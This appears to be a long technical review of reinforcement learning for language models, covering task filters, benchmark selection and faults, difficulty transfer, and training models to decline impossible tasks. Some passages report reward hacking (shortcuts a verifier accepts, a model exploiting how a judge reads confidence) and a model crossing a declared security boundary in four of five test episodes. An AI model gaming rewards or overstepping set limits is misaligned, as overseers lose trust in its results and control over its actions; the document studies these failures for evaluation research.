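Both models were evaluated on the same tests, so the training filter does not distort these results. The gains in mathematics and programming are small, although the training reward had risen significantly. Jaghouar and colleagues say larger general gains were difficult to make because QwQ-32B had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning. They did not train a 32-billion-parameter model on unfiltered data, so the table cannot show how much the filter contributed.

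Testing both 7-billion-parameter models from the smaller experiment on the same random sample of unseen problems would have shown which one learned more. Averaging the unfiltered run's reward over only the problems inside the difficulty band would have shown whether the easy and hard problems had obscured its progress. When other researchers tested filtered and unfiltered runs on common benchmarks, the effects ranged from nearly four points in one experiment by Bae and colleagues to no clear difference in the larger set of runs by Liang and colleagues.

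### Training rewards when the tasks change

If the filter also runs during training, the reward curve averages over different tasks at different times. *DAPO* reports that the number of tasks the model always solves keeps increasing during training. The program discards the answers to these tasks and draws other tasks, so the average gradually loses the tasks on which the model has improved most.

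Suppose half the tasks in a pool start with a pass rate of 50% and the other half with 2%. Training raises these rates to 98% and 20%. The program generates 16 rollouts per task and keeps only the groups that contain both passes and failures.

| Tasks and time | True pass rate (%) | Chance of keeping a group (%) | Average reward in kept groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks, start | 50 | Above 99 | 50 |
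| Harder tasks, start | 2 | 28 | 7 |
| Easier tasks, end | 98 | 28 | 93 |
| Harder tasks, end | 20 | 97 | 21 |

The average pass rate over the whole pool rises from 26% to 59%, and the model improves greatly on both kinds of task. But the average reward in the kept groups falls from 41% to 37%, because the harder tasks grow from 22% of those groups to 78%.

*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a study of multilingual training, gives a formula for the change in mixture: each kind of task's share of the kept groups is proportional to its share of the input multiplied by its chance of producing a group with more than one reward value. As that chance changes during training, its share of the kept groups can rise and then fall even if the input mixture stays the same. The researchers could not reconstruct the mixture of kept groups in their own runs because their logs did not identify the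 discarded groups.

*Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026), a paper on checking X-ray reports, cautions against using the average reward after filtering as a measure of learning. The researchers generated 16 outputs per group and replaced every group whose outputs all received the same reward before calculating the average. The average reward was between 0.50 and 0.54 over each run's 40 updates. The researchers used separate evaluations to measure what the model had learned.

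Removing tasks permanently has a similar effect. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a rule that drops a task from all later passes through the data once its recorded pass rate reaches 90%. In the earlier pool of 1,000 tasks, removing the 200 that the model nearly always solves would lower the final average from 55% to 44.5%. If the curve started at 39% with all the tasks included, it would rise by 5.5 points instead of 16.

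If the developer also replaces the removed tasks, the reward curve depends on how hard the replacements are. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that replaces questions with harder ones once the model has mastered them. A steady reward in such a run could mean that the model is improving as fast as the questions are getting harder.

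Changing how much help a model receives can also make training rewards misleading. Zhu and Han warn against comparing their methods by reward, since a model that sees more of the teacher's solution has an easier task. They instead compare accuracy on 200 fixed problems without hints. The methods with hints improved faster early on, but all four methods had reached broadly similar accuracy by the end of training.

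The average reward on the selected tasks is still useful for checking the selection. If a program is meant to choose tasks that the model solves half the time, an average near 0.5 suggests that the program is working. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) reports this average and the share of uniform groups to describe the questions its method selects, and uses validation accuracy to measure learning.

A developer can also get a meaningful trend from training data by following the same tasks throughout. Chakma and colleagues recorded every group's rewards before discarding the groups whose rewards were all the same. They fitted a straight line to each problem's rewards over 120 updates and averaged the slopes over a fixed set of problems. Each problem came up about seven times on average, so they could include all 156 problems that earlier researchers had labelled unlearnable. The last ten updates covered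 only 60 of these, so an average over those updates would have left out the other 96.

Tracking a fixed set of tasks removes the effect of a changing task mixture, but the model may still improve only on the tasks it practises. In Chen and colleagues' overtraining experiment, for instance, success on the training problems kept rising while validation accuracy stayed about the same.

### When filtering does not inflate the gain

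Filtering the training tasks does not bias a comparison on an independent test, where both models are tested on the same tasks and nobody chose those tasks using either model's results. The filter is then part of the training method, like the learning rate. If the model trained on filtered tasks scores ten points higher than the other model, filtering has produced a ten-point gain on that test, subject to the usual sampling error.

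Beliaev compared GRPO with and without the never-solved problems by scoring both models on the same 1,000 unseen problems. Chakma and colleagues also compared their two filters on held-out problems, and trained further models after removing the same numbers of problems at random. Random removal helps separate the effect of choosing particular tasks from the effect of having fewer.

Developers also need to test the starting model and the trained model under the same conditions, including the same token limit, number of attempts and verifier. If they save several versions of the model during training, they should choose among them using tasks outside the test set, because picking the version with the highest test score would bring back the bias that Hu and Tang measured.

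A test selected using the starting model's results can still support a fair comparison between two trained models. Suppose a developer collects 200 unseen tasks that the starting model failed eight times in a row, then tests one model trained with a filter and one trained without. Luck in the starting model's eight attempts favors neither trained model, so the difference between their scores is a fair estimate of the filter's effect on performance on those 200 tasks. Measuring each model's gain over the starting model, however, requires running the starting model on those tasks again.

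## What happens when the test set was selected by other rules

An independent test allows a fair comparison between a model trained on filtered tasks and one trained on the whole pool, but it can still fail to show the difference between them. If a feasibility filter does harm, the harm is probably greatest on tasks like those it removed, and tests range from having many such tasks to having almost none.

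### Five ways of choosing test tasks

Suppose that of every 100 tasks people bring to a model, current models can sometimes solve 60. Another 25 are sound but too hard for those models, and the last 15 are faulty, so no model passes them. A developer trains one model on filtered tasks and another on all tasks, using a method that can learn from failures. Both solve 70% of the 60 tasks. On the 25 hard tasks, the model trained on filtered tasks succeeds 4% of the time and the other succeeds 24% of the time. The table shows how the two models would score on different tests.

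| How the test's tasks were chosen | Filtered training (%) | Unfiltered training (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of what people bring | 43.0 | 48.0 | 5.0 |
| Same sample after people removed the faulty tasks | 50.6 | 56.5 | 5.9 |
| Only tasks that current models failed | 2.5 | 15.0 | 12.5 |
| Only tasks that current models solved | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0.0 |

The numbers are invented, but real tests follow each of these rules.

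SWE-bench, released in 2023, comes close to sampling from real use. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that each task pairs an issue, such as a bug report, from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the code change that resolved it. This excludes issues that nobody resolved. The remaining tasks include hard and faulty ones in the proportions the projects produced them, so any harm from filtering the training tasks would show up in the score. But a reader could not tell how many failures were due to faulty tasks.

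A test set can also be a whole competition, such as the latest AIME. The organisers choose the problems for students, so no model's results affect the selection, and nearly all the problems have a correct stored answer. Our ability to detect a filter's harm with such a test depends on whether the competition includes problems as hard as those the filter removed. With 30 problems a year, each is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a moderate drop in accuracy could easily go unnoticed.

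Another advantage of a new competition is that its problems are unlikely to be in the training data. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, traced about 1.45 million reinforcement learning tasks to their origins and found that nearly all came from 20 sources. They also found 36,148 tasks that closely matched problems in 14 mathematics tests, often with only the formatting changed. A developer who trains on such a collection and tests on an older competition may be measuring what the model has memorized.

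### Tests that people have checked

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified because it suspected that many SWE-bench tasks were impossible as posed. In one task, the issue describes a function that ignores one of its settings. To pass the hidden tests, the repaired code must display a warning in the exact words the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model can't see.

OpenAI had 93 software developers examine 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task on whether the description was complete and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A serious objection from any one of them removed the task. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so.

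GPT-4o solved 16% of the original test and 33.2% of the checked one when run with the best openly available agent software. Those scores imply that it solved about 8% of the removed tasks, so the reviewers also removed some solvable ones. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was probably too strict.

The reviewers also estimated how long each task would take an experienced engineer. OpenAI found that scores rose within each difficulty level, which suggests that the reviewers removed impossible tasks and didn't just make the test easier. But long tasks were much less likely to pass the review. About 22% of the 1,699 tasks, or roughly 377, would take more than an hour. OpenAI kept as many of these as it could, and 45 of them (12%) are in the final test. About 37% of the shorter tasks passed the review. Longer tasks may have more that can go wrong in their descriptions and tests.

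A checked test therefore removes much of the doubt about whether failures are due to the model, but it has a smaller share of long tasks than real work does. If a training filter also removed mostly long tasks, the model's weakness on them will have little effect on its score.

### Tests that keep what current models fail

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, collected from nearly 1,000 experts. Several leading models attempted each question before it could be submitted, and it was rejected if they answered correctly. A multiple-choice question passed only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 questions from over 70,000 logged attempts went on to human reviewers, who chose the final set.

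A test set made up of questions that models fail is roughly the reverse of what a feasibility filter selects. If a model was trained only on tasks it could already sometimes solve, such a test will contain mostly the kind of questions its developer removed from training, so it is the most likely to show how the filter harmed the model. It provides little information about whether the model is still reliable on ordinary questions.

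Phan and colleagues evaluated models that scored between 2.7% and 13.4%. They warn that low scores are partly a result of the selection, and they advise against treating small changes near zero as progress. Some correct answers were to questions that a model had failed during screening and then happened to get right.

Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share of questions with wrong stored answers. If the stored answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the screening. Suppose experts submit 70,000 questions, 5% of which have wrong stored answers, and the screening keeps 13,000. Nearly all of the 3,500 faulty questions would be kept, making up about 27% of what human reviewers receive.

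Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models, and a final review by their own experts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143, in some cases correcting only the explanation accompanying the answer. They could not settle the other 689. One of the revised questions was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. It asked how often drafts are accepted when both models are the same. The stored answer was less than 100%, because of small numerical differences in hardware calculations. The reviewers changed it to exactly 100%, which is what the algorithm implies.

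The table shows three models' scores on the text-only questions before and after the revision. The edited questions are those whose wording or stored answer changed.

| Model | All questions, original (%) | All questions, revised (%) | Edited questions, original (%) | Edited questions, revised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
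| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

For most of the models tested, scores on the whole test rose about 26% as much as scores on the edited questions, which implies that about a quarter of the text-only questions had been edited. The errors also affected comparisons between models. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 4.6 points on the original versions of the edited questions but trailed it by 3.6 points on the revised versions.

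The true effect of the errors may be somewhat smaller, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when deciding which questions to revise and how. Some of the new stored answers may therefore be ones that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this bias but does not rule it out.

### Tests that keep what reference models solve

Other researchers keep only tasks that models can solve to study one cause of failure. In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to flawed requests, such as those with missing details or false assumptions. They gave each task, with complete information, to three moderately capable models and kept it only if at least two succeeded. They then introduced a flaw into the request. Since the original task was solvable, they could attribute later failures to the flaw.

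The rule suits that purpose, but it leaves few hard tasks. If each of the three models solves a task with probability p, the chance of keeping it is

3p² − 2p³.

The chance of solving a task in at least two of three independent attempts is 97% for a pass rate of 0.9, 50% for 0.5, 10% for 0.2 and under 1% for 0.05. A model trained on filtered tasks will do well on the unflawed versions of such tasks, but its score will not measure how well it does on harder ones.

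The problem is worse when models from the same family screen both the training tasks and the test. Models in a family have usually been trained on much the same text, so they are likely to fail many of the same tasks, which are then missing from both collections. In the invented example, the two models would both score 70%, and the developer would conclude that filtering had done no harm.

The shared screening can also hide reward hacking. Suppose the verifier for some software tasks accepts a shortcut that models in this family often take. The training filter and the test screening both keep such tasks because the models pass them. Training then makes the shortcut more common, which raises the test score and looks like an improvement in ability. Screening the test with models from another family would help only if they did not take the same shortcut, so people would also need to read some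 passing rollouts.

### Whether training at one difficulty helps at another

The harm from leaving out hard tasks also depends on how far learning transfers. If practice on easy tasks improved performance on hard ones, removing the hard ones would do little harm.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested transfer in both directions. They took six collections of questions covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning, and gathered existing results for more than 4,000 language models on each. From these they estimated the difficulty of every question using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In the version they used, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

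1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 88% of the time if its ability is two units higher, and 12% of the time if its ability is two units lower. Fitting the formula to all the results at once gives a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model.

The researchers sorted each collection of questions into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest. They trained a separate copy of a model on each group and tested each copy on the other nine groups. They repeated this for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The training was supervised, so the models saw a correct response to every training question, including the hardest.

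Gains were usually largest on the difficulty groups next to the one used for training and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. Some models ended up worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest group improved on other easy questions but did much worse on those in the harder half. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions lowered its accuracy on easy ones. The exceptions were the Qwen models on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, which showed moderate transfer, and a set of school science questions, which showed almost no effect in either direction.

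Many of the groups were small. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, or about 1,200 per group, but the smallest collection has only 756, or about 76 per group. The standard error of a score on 76 questions can be nearly six points, and five passes through so few examples give fewer than 50 updates. The MMLU-Pro results are therefore much more reliable than those from the smallest collection.

Earlier work was more optimistic. According to Kordi and colleagues, Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data. Sun and colleagues found in the same year that models trained to write answers to easy problems did not always improve on harder ones, but that reward models, which score answers, could apply what they learned from easy problems to harder ones.

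Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers define difficulty. The 2024 studies relied largely on human judgments, such as school grade or expert ratings, which Kordi and colleagues found had little relation to difficulty for models. In one collection, questions with longer answers were slightly easier for models. An "easy" set chosen by people may therefore include many questions that are hard for a model, which would make transfer look stronger than it is. The earlier studies also compared two or three broad levels, and with levels that broad, much of the training data is close in difficulty to the test.

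The 2026 results from reinforcement learning, described earlier, are also mixed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that training on short arithmetic problems helped with longer ones if the model had seen both solution methods, but not if it had seen only one. Nguyen and colleagues found that prolonged training on hard problems made the model worse at problems it could already solve. Neither study tested ten levels of difficulty, as Kordi and colleagues did, so it is still unclear how quickly transfer fades under reinforcement learning.

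Transfer can also fail when the difficulty stays the same. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) uses planning problems that ask for the shortest time to finish a set of steps, some of which can run in parallel. It presents each problem in plain language, as a graph and as computer code. Models trained with GRPO on graphs or code did well on the form they were trained on but did not reliably improve on the plain-language version.

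The order of training also mattered. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 40 updates on graphs and then 40 on plain language solved 78% of the plain-language problems, compared with 70% after 80 updates on plain language alone and 43% when the order was reversed. So if a filter keeps mostly tasks of one form, perhaps because their verifier is more reliable, the model could be weak on other forms, and a test using only the kept form would not reveal it.

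Because transfer between difficulty levels is limited, a model trained on one difficulty band will probably improve most on test tasks in that band. Its performance on easier and harder tasks could stay flat or fall. Kordi and colleagues point out that tests made only of very hard questions, such as AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, give little information about performance on easier questions.

### Testing on the hardest solvable tasks

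Research on simulated robots and simple games offers a way to look for weaknesses that an average hides. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained small neural networks to find their way through randomly generated levels. In one simulation, a robot uses laser distance readings to reach a goal without hitting obstacles.

Their method chooses levels by learnability, their name for the reward variance p(1 − p). With the default settings, the program generates 5,000 random levels, runs the current model on them and keeps the 1,000 with the highest variance. For the next 50 updates, half of each batch comes from this list and the other half is new random levels. The program then builds a new list.

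Rutherford and colleagues tested a trained model on 10,000 randomly generated, solvable levels. The model attempted each level ten times, and they selected the levels where it did worst, such as the worst 1%. They then ran the model again on those levels and reported only the new results, because some levels would have been selected through bad luck in the first run.

On the single-robot task, all the methods had similar average success over the 10,000 levels. On each model's worst levels, networks trained on levels selected by variance did clearly better than those trained on random levels or on levels chosen by two established methods. Differences on so few levels barely change the average. If a model's success on the worst 1% of levels rises from 10% to 50%, its overall average rises by only 0.4 percentage points. In Minigrid, a standard maze game, most methods also did about equally well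 on a set of levels designed by hand, but their results again differed on the worst levels.

Because each model has its own worst levels, this measure doesn't compare models on the same tasks. Rutherford and colleagues therefore also compared the methods level by level, and the variance-based method solved more levels reliably than the others.

In another experiment, they scored levels by failure rate, 1 − p, which favors the hardest levels. This worked about as well as scoring by variance when the program could choose only from solvable levels, but it worked poorly when the program could choose from all levels, because it kept selecting impossible ones. Scoring by failure rate therefore requires knowing which tasks are solvable. A program can check whether a maze has a path to the goal, but most language-model tasks allow no such check.

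These results support selection by variance, but they do not show that a developer can safely discard every task outside the band. Half of each batch came from unselected random levels, so the networks kept training on levels of every difficulty. The researchers could also generate unlimited new levels, while a developer who buys software tasks has a fixed and expensive supply.

### When the test itself is wrong

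Examining the tasks a model does worst on is useful only if those tasks are sound. The later history of SWE-bench Verified shows how quickly faulty tasks can come to dominate that group.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced in February that the company would stop reporting scores on the test it had helped create. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

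They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or 82 of the 138:

- In 49 tasks, the tests required details of the code that the description did not mention. One imports a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that uses another name fails.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a code change that fixed three.
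- The other seven had various other faults.

All 82 tasks had passed the review by three developers in 2024, but the reviewers had missed faults that became noticeable only when a capable model kept failing.

The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the test. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best result. Someone using this test to compare filtered and unfiltered training could mistake that maximum for a limit on what the models had learned.

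In practice, models could exceed this ceiling because they had seen some of the answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. For one task, the tests require a setting called `edit_only` that the description does not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a statement that the setting had been added around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI also probed models from three companies, and each model could reproduce parts of task descriptions or original fixes.

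Feasibility filters have this problem too. A filter that keeps any task a strong model has solved would keep the `edit_only` task, although a model that had not memorised the software's history would have almost no chance of solving it. Removing all 138 often-failed tasks would also discard the 56 in which the engineers found no serious fault.

The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was good at finding tests that reject correct work. Tests that accept bad work would mostly be among the other 362 tasks, which nobody audited. Faults can also depend on the computer that runs the tests. Epoch AI runs only the 484 tasks it could validate on its own systems, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark as flawed.

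OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents reviewed the 731 public tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken, while human engineers found 249. The best score had nevertheless risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

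The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, but only 531 were sound by the first count and 482 by the second. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or 105 by the second. Some had tests that checked too little, so incomplete work could pass. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. Because models can pass broken tasks, removing those tasks can lower a score as well as raise it.

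### A test that includes the removed tasks

A developer can measure the downsides of a filter by setting aside a random sample of the task pool, perhaps 1,000 tasks, before measuring any pass rates. Related tasks, such as two versions of one problem or two bugs from the same part of a program, should all go in either the sample or the training pool. The duplicates that Huang and colleagues found suggest that the developer should also search the training set for close matches to the sample.

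The starting model then attempts every task in the sample. The developer applies the same filter planned for the training tasks, but only records which tasks it would remove. One practical schedule is to make eight attempts at each task, then 120 more at each task with no successes. If 400 of the 1,000 tasks have no successes after eight attempts, this takes 56,000 attempts in total. The developer then groups the tasks by success rate, for example into never solved, solved up to 10% of the time, 10–50%, 50–90% and above 90%, and uses fresh attempts to measure each group's baseline, for the reasons given in the discussion of gains.

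Huang and colleagues applied a simpler version of this grouping to training data. They sorted tasks into four groups by whether the model answered them correctly before and after reinforcement learning: failed both times, newly solved, newly failed, and solved both times. They describe tasks the model failed both times as unsolvable. But with only one attempt before training and one after, a task with an unchanged pass rate of 20% would be labelled unsolvable 64% of the time, and one with an unchanged pass rate of 50% would appear newly solved 25% of the time. Measuring pass rates over many attempts would make these groups far more reliable.

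Next, people need to examine the tasks that the starting model never solved and label each as sound, repairable, faulty or uncertain. They should do this without seeing how the trained models performed, because they may otherwise look hardest for faults in tasks that a favoured model failed. An independent solution is the best evidence that a task is sound. The uncertain group may be large, as it was for Zhai and colleagues, so the developer should report results with and without it.

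The developer then trains one model on the filtered tasks and one on the unfiltered tasks, with the same budget, and tests both on the whole sample. The results should include the share of tasks the filter removed and both models' scores in each group, with the never-solved tasks divided by label. In the invented example at the start of this section, the developer would report that the filter removed 40% of the tasks, that 25 of every 40 removed were sound, and that the models solved 4% and 24% of the sound ones. A customer whose work includes more hard tasks could reweight the groups to match that work.

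The sample has to include enough sound, never-solved tasks to compare models on them. If 300 of the 1,000 tasks are never solved and 60% of those are sound, 180 remain. Suppose one model solves 5% of them and another solves 10%. With one attempt per task, the standard error of the difference is up to about 2.8 points, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference of five points. Making several attempts per task would reduce the error, as would drawing a larger random sample of hard tasks from the same unfiltered pool. Repeating the training runs also matters, because two models trained the same way can differ by a few points.

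## How models trained on solvable tasks handle impossible ones

People often give models tasks that nobody could complete, such as repairing a program when a file is missing or booking a flight when the payment tool is down. The useful response is to stop and explain the problem. A model trained only on solvable tasks gets no practice at this and may learn to always produce an answer.

A task that a model never solves may be one of three kinds, and each calls for a different response:

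- The task is impossible, because information, a tool or a consistent specification is missing. The model should stop and name what is missing.
- The task is too hard for this model, although another solver could complete it. The model should try, then admit that it failed. Factual questions whose answers the model never learned also belong here.
- Nobody knows the answer, as with an open question in science. The model should say so.

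All three give a measured pass rate of zero, so a feasibility filter removes them together.

### Why answering pays better than declining

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns w and declining earns r. A model with probability p of answering correctly does better by answering when

p + (1 − p)w > r.

Under the usual grading, w and r are both 0, so answering scores higher on average than declining whenever p is above zero, and the same when p is zero.

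When only correct answers earn a reward, GRPO discourages a model from declining tasks it can sometimes solve. In a group of eight rollouts with two correct answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know", the "I don't know" earns 0 like the wrong answers, so it gets the same advantage of −0.58 and becomes less likely. On tasks the model can't solve, all eight rollouts earn 0 and every advantage is zero, so training doesn't favor "I don't know" over a made-up answer.

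A feasibility filter keeps only tasks the model sometimes solves. It might make refusals disappear faster, because it fills each batch with groups of rollouts that include both successes and failures. Putting impossible tasks back would not restore refusals if the grading still gives 0 to every honest rollout on those tasks.

### Adding unanswerable problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how training changes refusals and then tried to reverse the effect. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite problems from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,307 competition problems, to make them unanswerable. The model could delete a key fact, make one vague, add an unrealistic condition, refer to something the problem never introduced, or remove the question itself. In one original problem, the task is to find how many words a speech should have if it lasts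 30 to 45 minutes at 150 words per minute, which is impossible if either the duration or the speaking rate is missing.

Two of the researchers checked 300 rewritten problems and judged 87% of them properly unanswerable. Every problem, answerable or not, included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the answerable problems reduced refusal rates in all four models tested, in some cases by more than 80% relative to their starting values. Those starting values were low, since the models already answered most unanswerable questions. On a set of unanswerable word problems called UMWP, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the time before training and 8% after.

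In a second set of runs, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. A model received a reward of 1 for declining one of these and 0 for answering it. On answerable problems, it received a reward only for a correct answer. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions each model declined after training. SelfAware contains general questions without a known answer, such as where all aliens are located, and SUM is the researchers' own set.

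| Model | UMWP, ordinary | UMWP, with 10% | SelfAware, ordinary | SelfAware, with 10% | SUM, ordinary | SUM, with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 81 | 1 | 94 | 1 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 85 | 9 | 99 | 2 | 90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 79 | 1 | 70 | 0 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 | 4 | 16 | 35 | 0 | 1 |

Three of the four models learned to decline most unanswerable questions. The smallest model's average refusal rate on mathematics hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data, when the rate jumped to about 90%. It may have answered "I don't know" too rarely at first for training to reinforce that answer, much as a model can't learn from a task it never solves.

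Accuracy on answerable mathematics fell by an average of about two to four percentage points across five tests. The largest drops, of up to 10 points, were on a competition with only 40 problems. When half the data was unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

Some of that cost follows from the reward. Let q be the chance, judging from the text of a problem, that it is unanswerable, and s the model's chance of solving it if it is answerable. Declining earns q on average and answering earns (1 − q)s, so declining is better when

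q > s / (1 + s).

q must exceed one third for a problem the model would solve half the time, but only 9% for one it would solve a tenth of the time. The reward therefore encourages the model to decline hard problems on a slight suspicion that they are impossible, even though declining earns nothing when the problem is sound.

Training on mathematics also made the models refuse more often on SelfAware, and Shi and colleagues argue from this that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But the SelfAware questions they used are all unanswerable, and their answerable tests are all mathematics, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100% on SelfAware without losing points on the other tests.

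### Rewarding "I don't know" on any question

Another approach rewards a model for declining to answer, whether or not the question has an answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. By the formula above, a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds 10%. The training data combined trivia questions, longer questions and mathematics problems, and a quarter of the mathematics problems were unanswerable.

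GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards, so on an unanswerable problem, a reward of 0.1 for declining favors declining as strongly as a reward of 1 would. Wang and colleagues discarded groups with uniform rewards during training, but this rule keeps a group in which some rollouts decline and others answer, because their rewards differ.

The table shows Qwen3-4B before and after training, using the version of the method that the researchers adopted for most of their experiments.

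| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SelfAware, unanswerable questions declined | 53.9 | 96.5 |
| SUM, unanswerable problems declined | 5.5 | 74.2 |
| TriviaQA, correct answers | 33.7 | 45.4 |
| TriviaQA, wrong answers | 65.9 | 28.9 |
| SimpleQA, correct answers | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| SimpleQA, wrong answers | 70.6 | 13.0 |
| AIME 2025, correct answers | 50.0 | 47.5 |

TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions that have answers, so they test something SelfAware alone can't. On TriviaQA, the model declined about a quarter of the questions and still got more right than before, although it had trained on questions from the same source. On the much harder SimpleQA, it went from answering most questions wrongly to answering few at all.

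Another model, MiMo-7B, learned to decline questions before it learned more answers. Wang and colleagues saw its wrong answers on TriviaQA fall steeply in the first 40 updates, while its correct answers did not clearly rise until later. A model can decline many questions with the same response, but it has to learn each fact separately.

Reflection trained Beam to decline when unsure, using only questions that could be answered. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says the company wrote factual questions from web documents and removed those with false premises or several valid answers. A correct answer earned 1, declining earned 0.5 and a wrong answer earned 0, so answering had a higher expected reward than declining only if the model was more likely than not to be right. These questions made up about 3% of the tasks in one part of Beam's reinforcement learning.

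The starting model seldom declined, so Reflection first trained it on examples that were two-thirds refusals. It then sampled 16 responses from the model to each candidate question and discarded questions whose responses all earned the same reward. The responses to each remaining question had to include both refusals and attempted answers. A question with three refusals and 13 wrong answers would qualify, although a filter that counts only correct answers would have removed it.

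An earlier reward with five levels scored hedged answers differently from confident ones. It failed because the model learned to exploit how the judge inferred confidence from wording. Reflection replaced it with a reward that treated a hedged answer as a refusal.

Longer reasoning made Beam more likely to commit to a wrong answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* connects this with a finding it cites from AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, that longer reasoning leads to fewer refusals even on unanswerable questions. Before this training, Beam reasoning at length gave wrong answers to 41% of the test questions it declined when reasoning briefly. Afterwards, it did so for 12%.

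### Whether the filter or the reward is responsible

None of these experiments tests a feasibility filter. Shi and colleagues do not describe selecting problems by pass rate in the ordinary runs that reduced refusals. Those runs used problems meant to have answers and gave no reward for declining. The runs that restored refusals changed both the problems and the reward at once, by adding unanswerable problems and rewarding the model for declining them.

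A full test would vary the two separately. GRPO's formula predicts the following results:

| Never-solved tasks | Declining earns the same as a wrong answer | Declining earns more than a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Refusals become rarer | The model learns to decline only where the remaining tasks make it worthwhile |
| Kept | Refusals become rarer, and the extra tasks teach nothing unless the verifier passes bad work | The model also learns to decline tasks it cannot solve |

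The filter makes little difference in the first column but could matter a great deal in the second. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 0.1 for declining but first removes every task with no successes in eight attempts. This takes out the tasks on which declining was the better choice. The remaining tasks have measured pass rates of at least 12.5%, so answering has the higher expected reward on nearly all of them, and the model has almost no reason to decline.

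With Reflection's reward of 0.5 for declining, the same filter would leave some tasks useful for learning to decline, because declining earns a higher average reward than attempting any task with a pass rate below one half. Beam's training also shows that a model can learn to decline when trained only on answerable questions. The reward therefore matters more than the filter, which determines how many chances the model has to learn from that reward.

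A model that learns to decline trivia questions may still fail to recognise an impossible job. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a test in which the security company Gray Swan gave Beam a security exercise with a declared boundary. When a solution existed inside the boundary, Beam stayed within it in all five episodes. When the only solution lay outside, Beam crossed the boundary in four of five episodes. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 5% of the time. Gray Swan did not test a version of Beam without the refusal training, so the result can't show whether that training helped.

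### Tasks with a missing tool

Agents act through tools, so a task can become impossible for them when one tool is missing. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, created such tasks automatically. They had three strong models attempt tasks from four existing collections, recorded which tools each successful attempt used, and removed the tools that every successful attempt at a task had used. This turned 1,036 solvable tasks into ones that should be impossible. People checked 283 of them and found that about 94% were impossible.

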